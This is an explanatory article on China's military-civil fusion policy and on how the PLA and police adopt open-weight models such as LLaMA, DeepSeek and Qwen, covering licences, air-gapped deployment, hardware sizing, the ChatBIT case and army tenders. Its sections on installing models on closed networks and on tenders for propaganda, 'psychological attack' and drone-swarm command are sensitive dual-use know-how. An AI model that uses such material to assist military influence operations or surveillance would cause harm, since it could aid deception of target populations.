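# Military-civil fusion and the use of open-weight AI models by China's army and police

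## What military-civil fusion and open-weight models are

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, or MCF) is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of joining the country's civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, firms and staff. Its main military beneficiary is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the party's armed forces. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish many of their strongest models this way. Chinese leaders have struggled for decades to move civilian technology to the military, but the PLA and the Chinese police can download these civilian models like anyone else.

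### From Deng to Xi

The idea behind military-civil fusion predates the term. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Deng wanted the defence sector to help the civilian economy grow. Hu Jintao introduced the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and under Xi Jinping the emphasis shifted towards what civilian firms and laboratories could give the armed forces.

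Xi raised the policy to a national strategy in March 2015. Two years later the party created a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director. Every province then set up its own commission, with an office to do the daily work.

Military-civil fusion places different demands on different groups. The army's buyers are expected to open procurement to newcomers. In 2016 Xi's reforms broke up the General Armaments Department, an opaque and corruption-prone body that had run research and procurement, and split its work among new departments. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, list the changes that followed: official websites for competitive bidding, pricing rules for civilian contractors, and catalogues telling outsiders what equipment the army wanted. This part of the reform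 has also helped foreign researchers, who now use the PLA's published procurement notices as one of their main sources.

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, directed universities to become more involved in defence research and weapons development, according to Sun (2026) in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*. By that year more than 150 universities held credentials for classified weapons research.

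The state mostly uses money to draw firms into military-civil fusion (MCF). By 2022 it had opened more than 30 industrial demonstration bases, where companies willing to enter the defence supply chain could get tax breaks, subsidies and infrastructure. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the planned size of more than 35 MCF investment funds at over $68.5 billion. They added that some funds do not spend what they raise, and that some may claim to have raised more than they did.

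Mike Pence, then US vice president, and Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in 2019 and 2020 that Chinese law obliges every company to share its technology with the army. Kania and Laskai called this a myth. They wrote that the party-state hardly needs a law to make a company hand something over, but that MCF seems to rely more on incentives than coercion. In their view, orders cannot create the network of willing suppliers that the policy is meant to build.

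### A term that officials now avoid

The phrase "military-civil fusion" rarely appears in recent Chinese plans. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019. The outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan, from March 2021, omits it, as does the outline of the 15th, which the government issued on 13 March 2026.

*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, argues that China kept pursuing the policy but stopped publicizing it when American sanctions and visa bans made the label a liability. The evidence is mostly institutional. The party's charter, as revised in 2022, still lists MCF among the seven strategies it pledges to carry out. Provincial commissions in Shandong and Hainan kept working. The main text of Guangdong's plan for 2021 to 2025 contains nothing substantial on MCF, but an appendix mentions a forthcoming provincial plan for its "deep development",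 which nobody has published. A Qingdao laboratory shared by civilian oceanographers and the navy's submarine academy removed the term "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its research.

McFaul and colleagues are more cautious and call the reasons for the decline unclear, but they agree that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have not changed. The decline may be partly because a larger project has absorbed MCF. Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describes "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", an effort to pool strategic resources across civil and military, central and provincial, state and private bodies. Little about it is public, but Cheung cites a PLA scholar who says the MCF commission is in charge of designing and supervising it, which suggests that MCF's staff as well as its purpose have carried over.

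### Does the policy work?

Specialists disagree, and part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

Sceptics judge military-civil fusion by which companies are able to work for the military. Kania and Laskai concluded in 2021 that fusion was still mainly an aspiration, because state-owned conglomerates dominated defence, few private companies took part, and those that tried faced slow licensing and strict secrecy rules. Five years later, Liao and Arostegui see similar barriers. Ten state-owned groups still dominate the industry, and only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval as defence suppliers by 2019. That number has since grown, but many supposedly private firms in the sector are subsidiaries of the same state groups. Sceptics also take the leadership's repeated calls for fusion as a sign that it hasn't yet been achieved.

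Other assessments focus on MCF's results. Writing for the US Marine Corps University, Major Lee (2025) argues that MCF has sped up the PLA's modernisation even though bureaucratic delay and poor coordination hold research back. Two years after the sceptical brief, Kania told a US congressional commission that MCF was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States, and that its effect might be greatest in new fields such as robotics and AI (*The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, 2023). Liao and Arostegui themselves credit the policy with visible gains in dual-use research, including drone swarms and AI-assisted command systems.

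Sun makes the strongest claim, that the system already works without requiring anyone's consent. His example is Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou. In 2022 it signed a public pledge not to weaponise its machines, but two years later Chinese state television showed its four-legged robots carrying assault rifles in exercises with Cambodia. Unitree says that it is a civilian business and that third parties modified the robots, and Sun believes it. State tax breaks had helped the firm grow, and nearly 30 Chinese universities had bought its products, including some that do weapons research. One of those wrote in its purchasing documents that it wanted the robot for "weapon science and technology".

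This one case shows that a civilian product can reach the army without the maker's consent, but not how often that happens or how much the army gains. It is also hard to tell how much the policy itself contributes. CSET's data on AI contracts include many suppliers that report no state ownership, but McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether MCF is the reason. An army with a growing budget for AI would attract sellers even without the policy.

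How well fusion works also depends on the sector. Liao and Arostegui's example of failure is the slow improvement of the turbofan engine for the J-20 fighter, a field where a newcomer would need factories, test stands and years of secret work. Software is easier to enter. The developer of a published AI model also avoids most of the barriers that the sceptics describe, because someone else can take a copy, seek the licence, pass the secrecy review and bid for the contract.

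### Weights, licences and control

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they stay fixed. To produce answers, a computer needs only the weights and a fairly short program that specifies how to multiply them.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The customer sends text and gets text back. The developer can log every question, refuse to answer some, limit the customer's use or close the account.

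*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone can run it outside the developer's app or programming interface. Many models, including DeepSeek's, are available both through the developer's app and as downloadable weights. A statement that "the police use DeepSeek" therefore leaves open whether the company could see or stop what they do with it. Armies have some of the strictest data privacy requirements of any user. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, says that being able to run a model on their own servers is crucial for users with strict data privacy requirements.

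The licence determines what a user may legally do with the files. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work as long as copies keep the copyright notice. It doesn't restrict who may use the work or for what purpose, and it doesn't require users to report back. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which is nearly as permissive and adds a grant of patent rights. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a modified MIT licence that requires attribution from products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, thresholds that police bureaus are unlikely to reach. DeepSeek and Alibaba had used stricter terms a few months earlier. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, and Alibaba restricted some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research.

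The Chinese military and police cases often involve two ways of changing a model, fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which changes its weights slightly. BOE, a maker of display panels, built its "Blue Whale" model by adding manufacturing expertise and production-line data to open Chinese models, and an army institute could do the same with field manuals. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek had R1 generate worked solutions and used them to train smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These were based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3, from the American company Meta. They imitate much of R1's reasoning and cost far less to run.

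### From a public download to a closed network

Suppose a military research institute wants an assistant that can answer questions about its classified files, but its network isn't connected to the internet.

To put an open-weight model on a closed network, a member of staff or a contractor downloads the weights from a public site such as Hugging Face onto an ordinary computer, checks that the files are complete, and carries them across on a disk. The download site may record an internet address, but it has no record of the disk or of later copies made from it. Meinhardt and colleagues note that, for this reason, no central source has the full picture of where open models end up.

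The institute then chooses its hardware, which determines how large a model it can run and how many people can use it at once. Free software for running open models already exists for Nvidia's chips and for several Chinese ones.

So far, the model can draw only on its developer's training. To connect it to internal documents, engineers usually leave the weights unchanged and add a search system, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits the institute's files into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an officer types a question, the program converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt along with the question. The model then uses those passages to write its answer. The institute can add or withdraw a document without retraining the model, and can enforce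 clearance levels by searching only the files the officer may read.

If the answers are still poor, the institute can fine-tune the model. Retrieval gives the model facts, but fine-tuning is better for teaching it how to do a task, such as following the format of an intelligence summary or using the vocabulary of radar engineers. Fine-tuning requires a few thousand good examples and, temporarily, more computing power. A common shortcut is to freeze the original weights and train only a small set of additional ones.

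Most army units and police bureaus have no staff to do this work, so they hire an integrator, a company that installs and adapts a model made by someone else. The integrator supplies the servers, loads the model, builds the user interface, links the system to existing databases, sets up accounts and access rights, and trains the staff. When the developer publishes a better model, the integrator can download it and swap it in.

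No one needs the developer's permission to use an open-weight model, or has to tell the developer about it. The developer made its last binding decision when it published the files. It can still choose to be involved. DeepSeek has reportedly set up systems on the premises of Chinese public-sector clients, and state media have described local governments that send feedback to its model team. But this involvement is optional, so a contract that names DeepSeek's model is weak evidence about what the company knew or did.

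### How much hardware it takes

The first constraint is memory, because the chips that run the model must hold all its weights. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bytes used to store each one.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a common format, takes 140 GB of memory. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek released it at one byte each, so it takes 671 GB. R1 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each word, which greatly reduces the computation, but the full set must stay in memory because the next word may need different ones. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard data-centre chips of recent years, have 80 GB each.

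| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | Fewest 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion, compressed | 0.5 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| 671 billion, compressed | 0.5 | 336 GB | 5 |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 |

A typical AI server holds eight such chips, with 640 GB of memory in total, so R1 in its original form is slightly too large for one server and needs two. Engineers can fit it on one by storing each weight in half a byte, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

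These are minimums, because running the model takes memory beyond the weights. As it reads and writes, a model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation, so that it does not have to compute them afresh each time. For a 70-billion-parameter model with the design of Llama 3, this store has two sets of values in each of 80 layers, with 8 groups of 128 numbers in each set, at two bytes a number:

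2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about a third of a megabyte.

Two 80 GB chips have 160 GB of memory, of which the model's weights take up 140 GB. The remaining 20 GB can hold about 61,000 tokens, or somewhat fewer in practice because the software also needs working memory. All users share this space, so seven people who each have an 8,000-token report open would nearly fill it. Four chips would leave 180 GB free, enough for about 550,000 tokens, or more than sixty such users.

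Full fine-tuning typically needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 1,120 GB, or 14 chips before counting any working space. The shortcut with frozen weights needs little more memory than running the model.

A provincial police department could run a capable model on one server, and a research institute could run one of the largest on two or three. Either could buy the hardware with an ordinary equipment budget. Training such a model from scratch takes thousands of chips, an expense that later users avoid because the developer has published the weights.

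### What counts as evidence

Evidence of Chinese military AI use can be ranked from weakest to strongest as a patent, a purchase request and a working system, though reports often treat all three as equivalent.

1. A paper or patent shows that researchers had an idea and perhaps built a prototype. Academics gain from publishing whether or not anyone adopts the work.
2. A tender, a published request for suppliers to bid, shows what a unit wants. The unit may still change its mind or find no acceptable bidder.
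3. An award notice shows that a supplier won the contract, and sometimes the price.
4. Delivery means that the unit received a system and accepted it.
5. Routine use means that staff rely on it in their daily work.
6. Use in operations means that it played a part in a real mission, whether a military action, an arrest or a covert campaign.

There is much less public evidence above the third rung. Liao and Arostegui found that almost no information about how contracts were carried out reaches the public. The award notices themselves are only a sample, and McFaul and colleagues warn that their collection excludes everything classified and does not represent the PLA's purchases as a whole. Above that level, outsiders depend on what a unit or its supplier chooses to publicize, on leaks, and occasionally on traces that users leave by mistake. State television showed Unitree's armed robots in an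 exercise, which proves that the army had them and had tried them out, but not that any unit would use them in war.

Open-weight models can be harder to trace than equipment such as fighter engines, which a unit has to buy in a purchase that may leave a record. A unit with a spare server can download a model and be using it within days, without a tender, contract award or supplier. Procurement records may therefore omit systems that are in daily use. They may also list systems that never worked.

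## ChatBIT, an army research tool built on Meta's Llama

In June 2024 a Chinese defence journal published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. The paper's six authors had made the chatbot by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models. Reuters brought the paper to wide attention on 1 November with a story by Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told Reuters the paper was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models for military purposes.

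*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has six authors. Two worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The other four came from universities, three of them from the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably explain the tool's name. Beijing's municipal science fund supported the work. The project was a small-scale case of military-civil fusion, in which university staff and city money helped build a tool for army analysts.

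ChatBIT is designed for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news reports and is unrelated to open-source software. Its developers complained that existing language models made up facts too often for analysts to rely on them, and hoped training on military material would help.

### Which Llama it was

Zhang and colleagues' abstract names ChatBIT's base model as "LLaMA-13B", with no 2, so it was almost certainly the first-generation model with 13 billion parameters. Press accounts disagree about the version. One copy of Pomfret and Pang's Reuters story names "Llama 2 13B" and says that Meta released it in February 2023, but Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives the release date as 18 July. The February release was the first LLaMA. Another copy of the story, in the Pakistani business magazine Profit, has "an earlier Llama 13B" instead. Sunny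 Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, ties ChatBIT to Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first generation.

The version matters because Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. In March 2023 someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, as the security news site CyberScoop reported, and copies spread quickly. In June 2023 U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive that anyone in the world could now get the model "without monitoring or oversight".

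Neither Reuters nor Cheung reports how the Beijing team got its copy. It may have come from the leak, or from Meta if one of the universities had applied for it. Either way, the best-known case of an army exploiting an open model began with one that Meta had tried to restrict. Meta dropped that restriction when it published Llama 2.

### What 100,000 records can teach a model

The team collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. Cheung's account indicates that they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

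None of this was expensive. In a very similar project, described in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), mostly American university researchers turned the same LLaMA-13B into a general chatbot. Training it on 70,000 conversations took a day on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost about $300. ChatBIT's training set was roughly 40% larger. At two bytes per parameter, ChatBIT's weights take up 26 GB of memory, so the model fits on a single data-centre chip.

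Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" and that she wondered what the researchers had achieved. If the records averaged 300 tokens each, they would contain 30 million tokens in total. LLaMA's original training used about a trillion, more than 30,000 times as many.

Meta had an interest in playing the tool down, though, and the comparison is a little unfair. Fine-tuning always uses far less data than the original training, and Vicuna's 70,000 conversations were enough to make a usable chatbot because the underlying model already had most of the knowledge it needed. ChatBIT's records could likewise teach LLaMA to answer in a military style, but they could add only the facts they contained. For everything else, ChatBIT depended on what LLaMA had learned from a general collection of mostly English text. *HuaTuo*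 (2023), a paper on a Chinese medical version of LLaMA, called LLaMA's performance on Chinese tasks subpar for that reason.

The records came from the public internet, so the experiment also does not measure what the PLA could do with a model trained on its own classified reporting.

### The test, and the 90% figure

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B. ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points on three versions of ROUGE.

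BLEU and ROUGE count how many words, or runs of words, a model's answer shares with a reference answer that the testers consider correct. ROUGE-1, in its simplest form, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "The missile has a range of 3,000 kilometres", the answer "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres" matches seven of the eight words and scores 88%, although it is wrong by a factor of ten. The answer "It can hit targets 3,000 kilometres away" is right but matches only two words and scores 25%.

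These measures are therefore a poor test of whether ChatBIT makes up fewer facts, as it was supposed to. They also favour a model that has learned the phrasing of military texts. Vicuna had the same base model as ChatBIT but no military training, so ChatBIT's win is not surprising.

Cheung describes two sample answers from the paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT accurately described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, and Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also explained a Chinese method for rating weapons in more depth than Vicuna, whose answer was superficial. The answers suggest that the training had some effect, but they may not be typical because the authors chose which ones to print.

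Many news reports also said that ChatBIT had about 90% of the ability of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model* attributed that claim to the Chinese researchers. Reuters, however, had written that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The figure probably came from a claim about Vicuna, since Cheung's analysis applies it to that model and cites LMSYS.

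LMSYS researchers put 80 questions to Vicuna and ChatGPT, and used GPT-4 only to score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, which is where "90% of ChatGPT" comes from. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which rival's answers GPT-4 scored alongside it, and LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". The 90% figure thus compares Vicuna with ChatGPT, a weaker model than GPT-4, and no published comparison of ChatBIT with GPT-4 supports it.

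It is also unclear whether anyone in the army used the tool, since the public evidence is a paper about a prototype. According to Cheung, the authors argued that its results showed it was ready for military question-answering and operational support. They also wrote that they would explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. Reuters could not establish whether ChatBIT had entered service, and China's defence ministry did not reply to its questions.

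### Why the licence did not stop it

Meta had forbidden military use from the start. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first model, allows only non-commercial research and rules out "military purposes" and surveillance. The policy for later versions prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and Meta kept that wording for Llama 4 in 2025.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back*, that the role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant. It said China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in the AI race and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

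Meta could do very little beyond issuing statements. A company has to learn of a breach before it can enforce a licence, and ChatBIT became known only because its developers published a paper. Breaching the LLaMA licence automatically ends the user's permission to use the model, but the model still works because it runs without contacting Meta. Meta could sue in San Mateo County, California, where the licence requires all disputes to be heard. If it won, it would have to ask Chinese courts, which answer to the Communist Party, to enforce the judgment against the party's own army.

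Meta might struggle to enforce its licence even against a defendant in California. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that an owner can normally set licence conditions because copying the work without permission would infringe copyright. But courts may well regard model weights as purely functional, and copyright does not protect purely functional things. Meta would then have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the parties to it. Someone who got LLaMA from a torrent may never have agreed to Meta's terms.

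Henderson and Lemley also found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, not even the makers of image generators, whose users were openly producing fake sexual images of real people. Henderson and Lemley would rather legislatures banned harmful uses directly, which might work against American offenders but would not help against a foreign army.

Licence terms restrain those with something to lose, such as companies with lawyers, assets and customers in the United States, so in practice Meta's ban restrained American defence contractors more than it did the PLA.

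### Meta opens Llama to the US military

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta exempted US defence and national security agencies from the ban, along with contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). His examples ranged from aircraft maintenance records to a project at Scale AI, a data company, that was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". A spokesperson confirmed that the exception also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to NDTV's *Meta opens its AI models to US defence agencies and contractors*.

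Scale AI's Defense Llama is close to an American equivalent of ChatBIT. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national AI models, compares the two. Scale AI trained Defense Llama on military doctrine and international humanitarian law to answer defence questions in the style of US intelligence reports.

Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, thought the announcement was unlikely to be a reply to Reuters, despite its timing, because nobody could assemble so many partners in a few days. But he thought Meta was trying to prevent the sort of reaction that the Reuters story had caused in Washington.

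Critics of open release took ChatBIT as proof that the practice depends on trusting users, and that an adversary will break that trust. Cheung called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" and asked for stronger oversight. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed the need for a bill to extend export controls to AI models. Others objected to Meta's exception for military agencies. AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) argued that the exception appeared to violate the company's own policy and posed a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama.

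Others defended openness. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), an article from the Center for a New American Security, accepted that open weights involve a real trade-off between control, security and innovation. But it argued that the world would build on somebody's open models, and that policymakers should instead ask whether these would be American or Chinese. Clegg's post made much the same case. William Hannas of CSET doubted that restriction could work at all, telling Reuters he saw no way to keep China out of "the cookie jar".

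ChatBIT supports the critics' argument about enforcement, since the licence plainly failed, but it is weak evidence that Meta had strengthened the Chinese army. It was a cheap adaptation of a model that was already 16 months old, and it had no confirmed users.

### From Llama to Chinese base models

The ChatBIT team could have chosen a Chinese model instead of LLaMA. By early 2023, Chinese developers had released models built for Chinese text, including ChatGLM, which grew out of work at Tsinghua University. Other military researchers chose these models. In December 2024, Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported in *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction* that they had fine-tuned a GLM model to extract names, relationships and events from public material. Their subject was close to ChatBIT's, and they did not need an American model. Most of them worked for an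 institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 a month later removed most of the remaining reasons to prefer Llama. R1 was far stronger than any model the ChatBIT team had used, worked well in Chinese and came with no ban on military use. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found that the PLA and the defence industry had very likely used a mix of foreign and Chinese models, including some from Meta and OpenAI. Haver judged it very likely that the PLA then adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. The evidence includes a contractor's claim to have supplied the army with a DeepSeek-based tool for open-source intelligence, which was also ChatBIT's intended use.

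Switching to R1 does not always mean abandoning American models. The 70-billion-parameter version is built on Llama 3, so a unit that installs it is running a Chinese adaptation of Meta's weights.

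## Army tenders that name DeepSeek, Qwen and other models

Since 2025, analysts, reporters and congressional investigators have searched the PLA's procurement notices for the names of commercial language models. They have found requests for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers. These notices are the best public evidence that the Chinese army wants open-weight models, because they show that military units were ready to spend money, whereas the ChatBIT paper showed that a few researchers had tried an idea. The notices reveal much less about what the army has received.

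### Counting the notices

The Jamestown Foundation made the first count in October 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found "dozens" of documents from the previous six months in which the army explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models, but it gave no exact figure. According to Reuters, Cheung had gone through several hundred tenders on the PLA's procurement portal. He and Lau conceded that military AI notices are a small share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted there each day.

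That would come to more than four million notices in six months, which is hard to reconcile with other data. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a report by Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese business, draws on about 850,000 PLA procurement records going back to 2020. At 25,000 a day, the portal would post that many in 34 days. The larger figure may include every correction and order for food or printer paper, but Cheung and Lau do not explain it. On either figure, the DeepSeek notices are a tiny part of what the army buys.

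*China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), collected more than 9,000 AI-related army tenders from 2023 and 2024, or about 2,250 every six months. If the army kept up that rate in 2025, fifty notices naming DeepSeek would be about 2% of its AI tenders over six months. The share is low partly because CSET's definition includes autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and data storage, most of which have no use for a language model. Datenna searched only for two Chinese words, meaning roughly "smart" and "intelligence", and found 1,617 tenders in more than five years.

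Reuters published its own review in the same week as Jamestown's. Its reporters read hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen tenders from 2025 in which PLA bodies indicated that they would use DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters its study before publication. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen, which may be partly because notices disappear from the internet. The notices that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot look them up.

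CSET has a large collection but has not published a count of the tenders that name a model. Probasco and colleagues searched a larger set of procurement documents for AI-related words, then used an OpenAI model to classify each result as AI-related or not and to translate it. They then read many of the documents by hand, checking the Chinese originals. They write that DeepSeek's models are among those the army requested, citing an opinion article that two of them published in December 2025. But their documents stop in December 2024, a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so either the requests were for earlier, much less famous models or Probasco and colleagues had later notices in mind.

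In April 2026, two of the same authors, McFaul and Bresnick, described later notices in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The paper draws on thousands of AI-related documents from the previous three years. It reports requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-technology company iFlytek and others, and quotes several from 2025, but it too gives no total.

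Some reports that appear to confirm Jamestown's study only repeat it. In December 2025, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2025) reported on a letter from the Republican chairs of nine congressional committees, and also reported that there were tenders naming DeepSeek from April to October of that year. Jamestown's study covers the same months, so this is probably the same finding.

On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China issued a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Its press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), shows that the report is mainly about the American companies that build these models into their products. None of the report's five headline findings concerns the Chinese army's purchases. The committees also examined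 military procurement records, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an article from an Indian news agency, describes five notices that they cite, the earliest from October 2024.

"Dozens" and "a dozen" are therefore the only published counts, both from 2025 and both mainly about DeepSeek. The individual requests are more informative.

### What the army asked for

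Eight of the notices are dated at least to the month. Two others, for controlling unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack", have no published date.

| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM (Zhipu) | Military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | Cyber training range | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | "DeepSeek-70B", "Qwen-32B" | Research on radar and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
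| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, documents, flight paths, images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command system | IANS |
| May, probably 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software development without internet | IANS |
| 2 July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records | IANS |
| 10 July, 2025 or 2026 | DeepSeek | Cyber training range | IANS |

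IANS gives no year for the last three notices, but news agencies usually leave out the year when it is the current one, which suggests 2026. The May notice also fits 2026 better than 2025, because the army wanted to run Kimi on a closed network and Moonshot did not publish the weights of a full-size Kimi model until July 2025.

### Translation, paperwork and medical records

In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model for "multilingual translation, key information extraction, intelligent Q&A" and drafting documents. The unit also wanted the system to analyse flight paths and compare images. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 could do the language tasks, but they process only text, so the supplier would have had to add other software for the images and probably for the flight paths. A tender for a "DeepSeek system" can therefore include tasks that the DeepSeek model would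 not perform.

The army was already trying to buy most of these products before DeepSeek was well known, and DeepSeek gave suppliers a better component for them. Probasco and colleagues found requests from 2023 and 2024 for machine translation from English, Ukrainian, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, and from Uighur and Tibetan, which are spoken inside China. Other units asked for live translation of foreign broadcasts, or for software to compile weekly and monthly reports from the information they gathered.

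The GLM notice of October 2024 is the oldest that the House committees cite. The unit wanted Zhipu's models on a military office network, where it could adapt them to its own needs. It is unclear whether open release mattered, because Zhipu published the weights of some smaller GLM models but also sold its larger ones for installation on customers' own machines, and the unit may have wanted a paid product.

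The July request for medical software is the most ordinary of the group, since a civilian hospital might want the same thing. The buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to run locally, help write medical records, check their quality and assist doctors with clinical decisions. The health records of serving soldiers are also militarily sensitive, which is a good reason to keep them off a developer's servers.

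CSET's collection would probably leave out requests like this, because it does not count medical systems as AI-related purchases. Its published examples therefore make the army's interest in language models look somewhat more warlike than it is.

### Command, propaganda and cyber training

One unit asked for a command and control system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles, with DeepSeek as a component. McFaul and Bresnick write that such a system could help coordinate drone swarms.

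A language model would be poorly suited to flying a drone, because it writes its answer one token at a time and can take seconds to finish, while a drone has to correct its course many times a second. It is better suited to turning an officer's order into a list of tasks, which conventional software then assigns to the vehicles. The full R1 would have to run at a command post, because few vehicles could carry the hardware it needs, but one of the small distilled versions could run on board.

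As with translation, the army wanted this capability before the model existed. One of the tenders from 2023 and 2024 was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

In January 2026, the army requested servers for an "intelligent command information system" and specified that they should support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. The phrase "development work" suggests that the army had yet to build at least part of the system. The models' role in the system is not clear from the public description, and could range from summarising messages to recommending actions.

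Another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. Chinese military writers treat psychological warfare as a way to weaken an enemy's morale and influence its leaders' decisions. In earlier tenders for such systems, the army asked for a library of fake video, sound and text in at least ten languages, portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet, and a language model that would search the internet for information about the targets of influence campaigns.

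DeepSeek's V3 and R1 cannot produce pictures or sound, although McFaul and Bresnick mention deepfakes in connection with the DeepSeek request. A unit would more likely use the models to write messages, translate them and adapt them to different audiences. This unit's intended audience is unknown.

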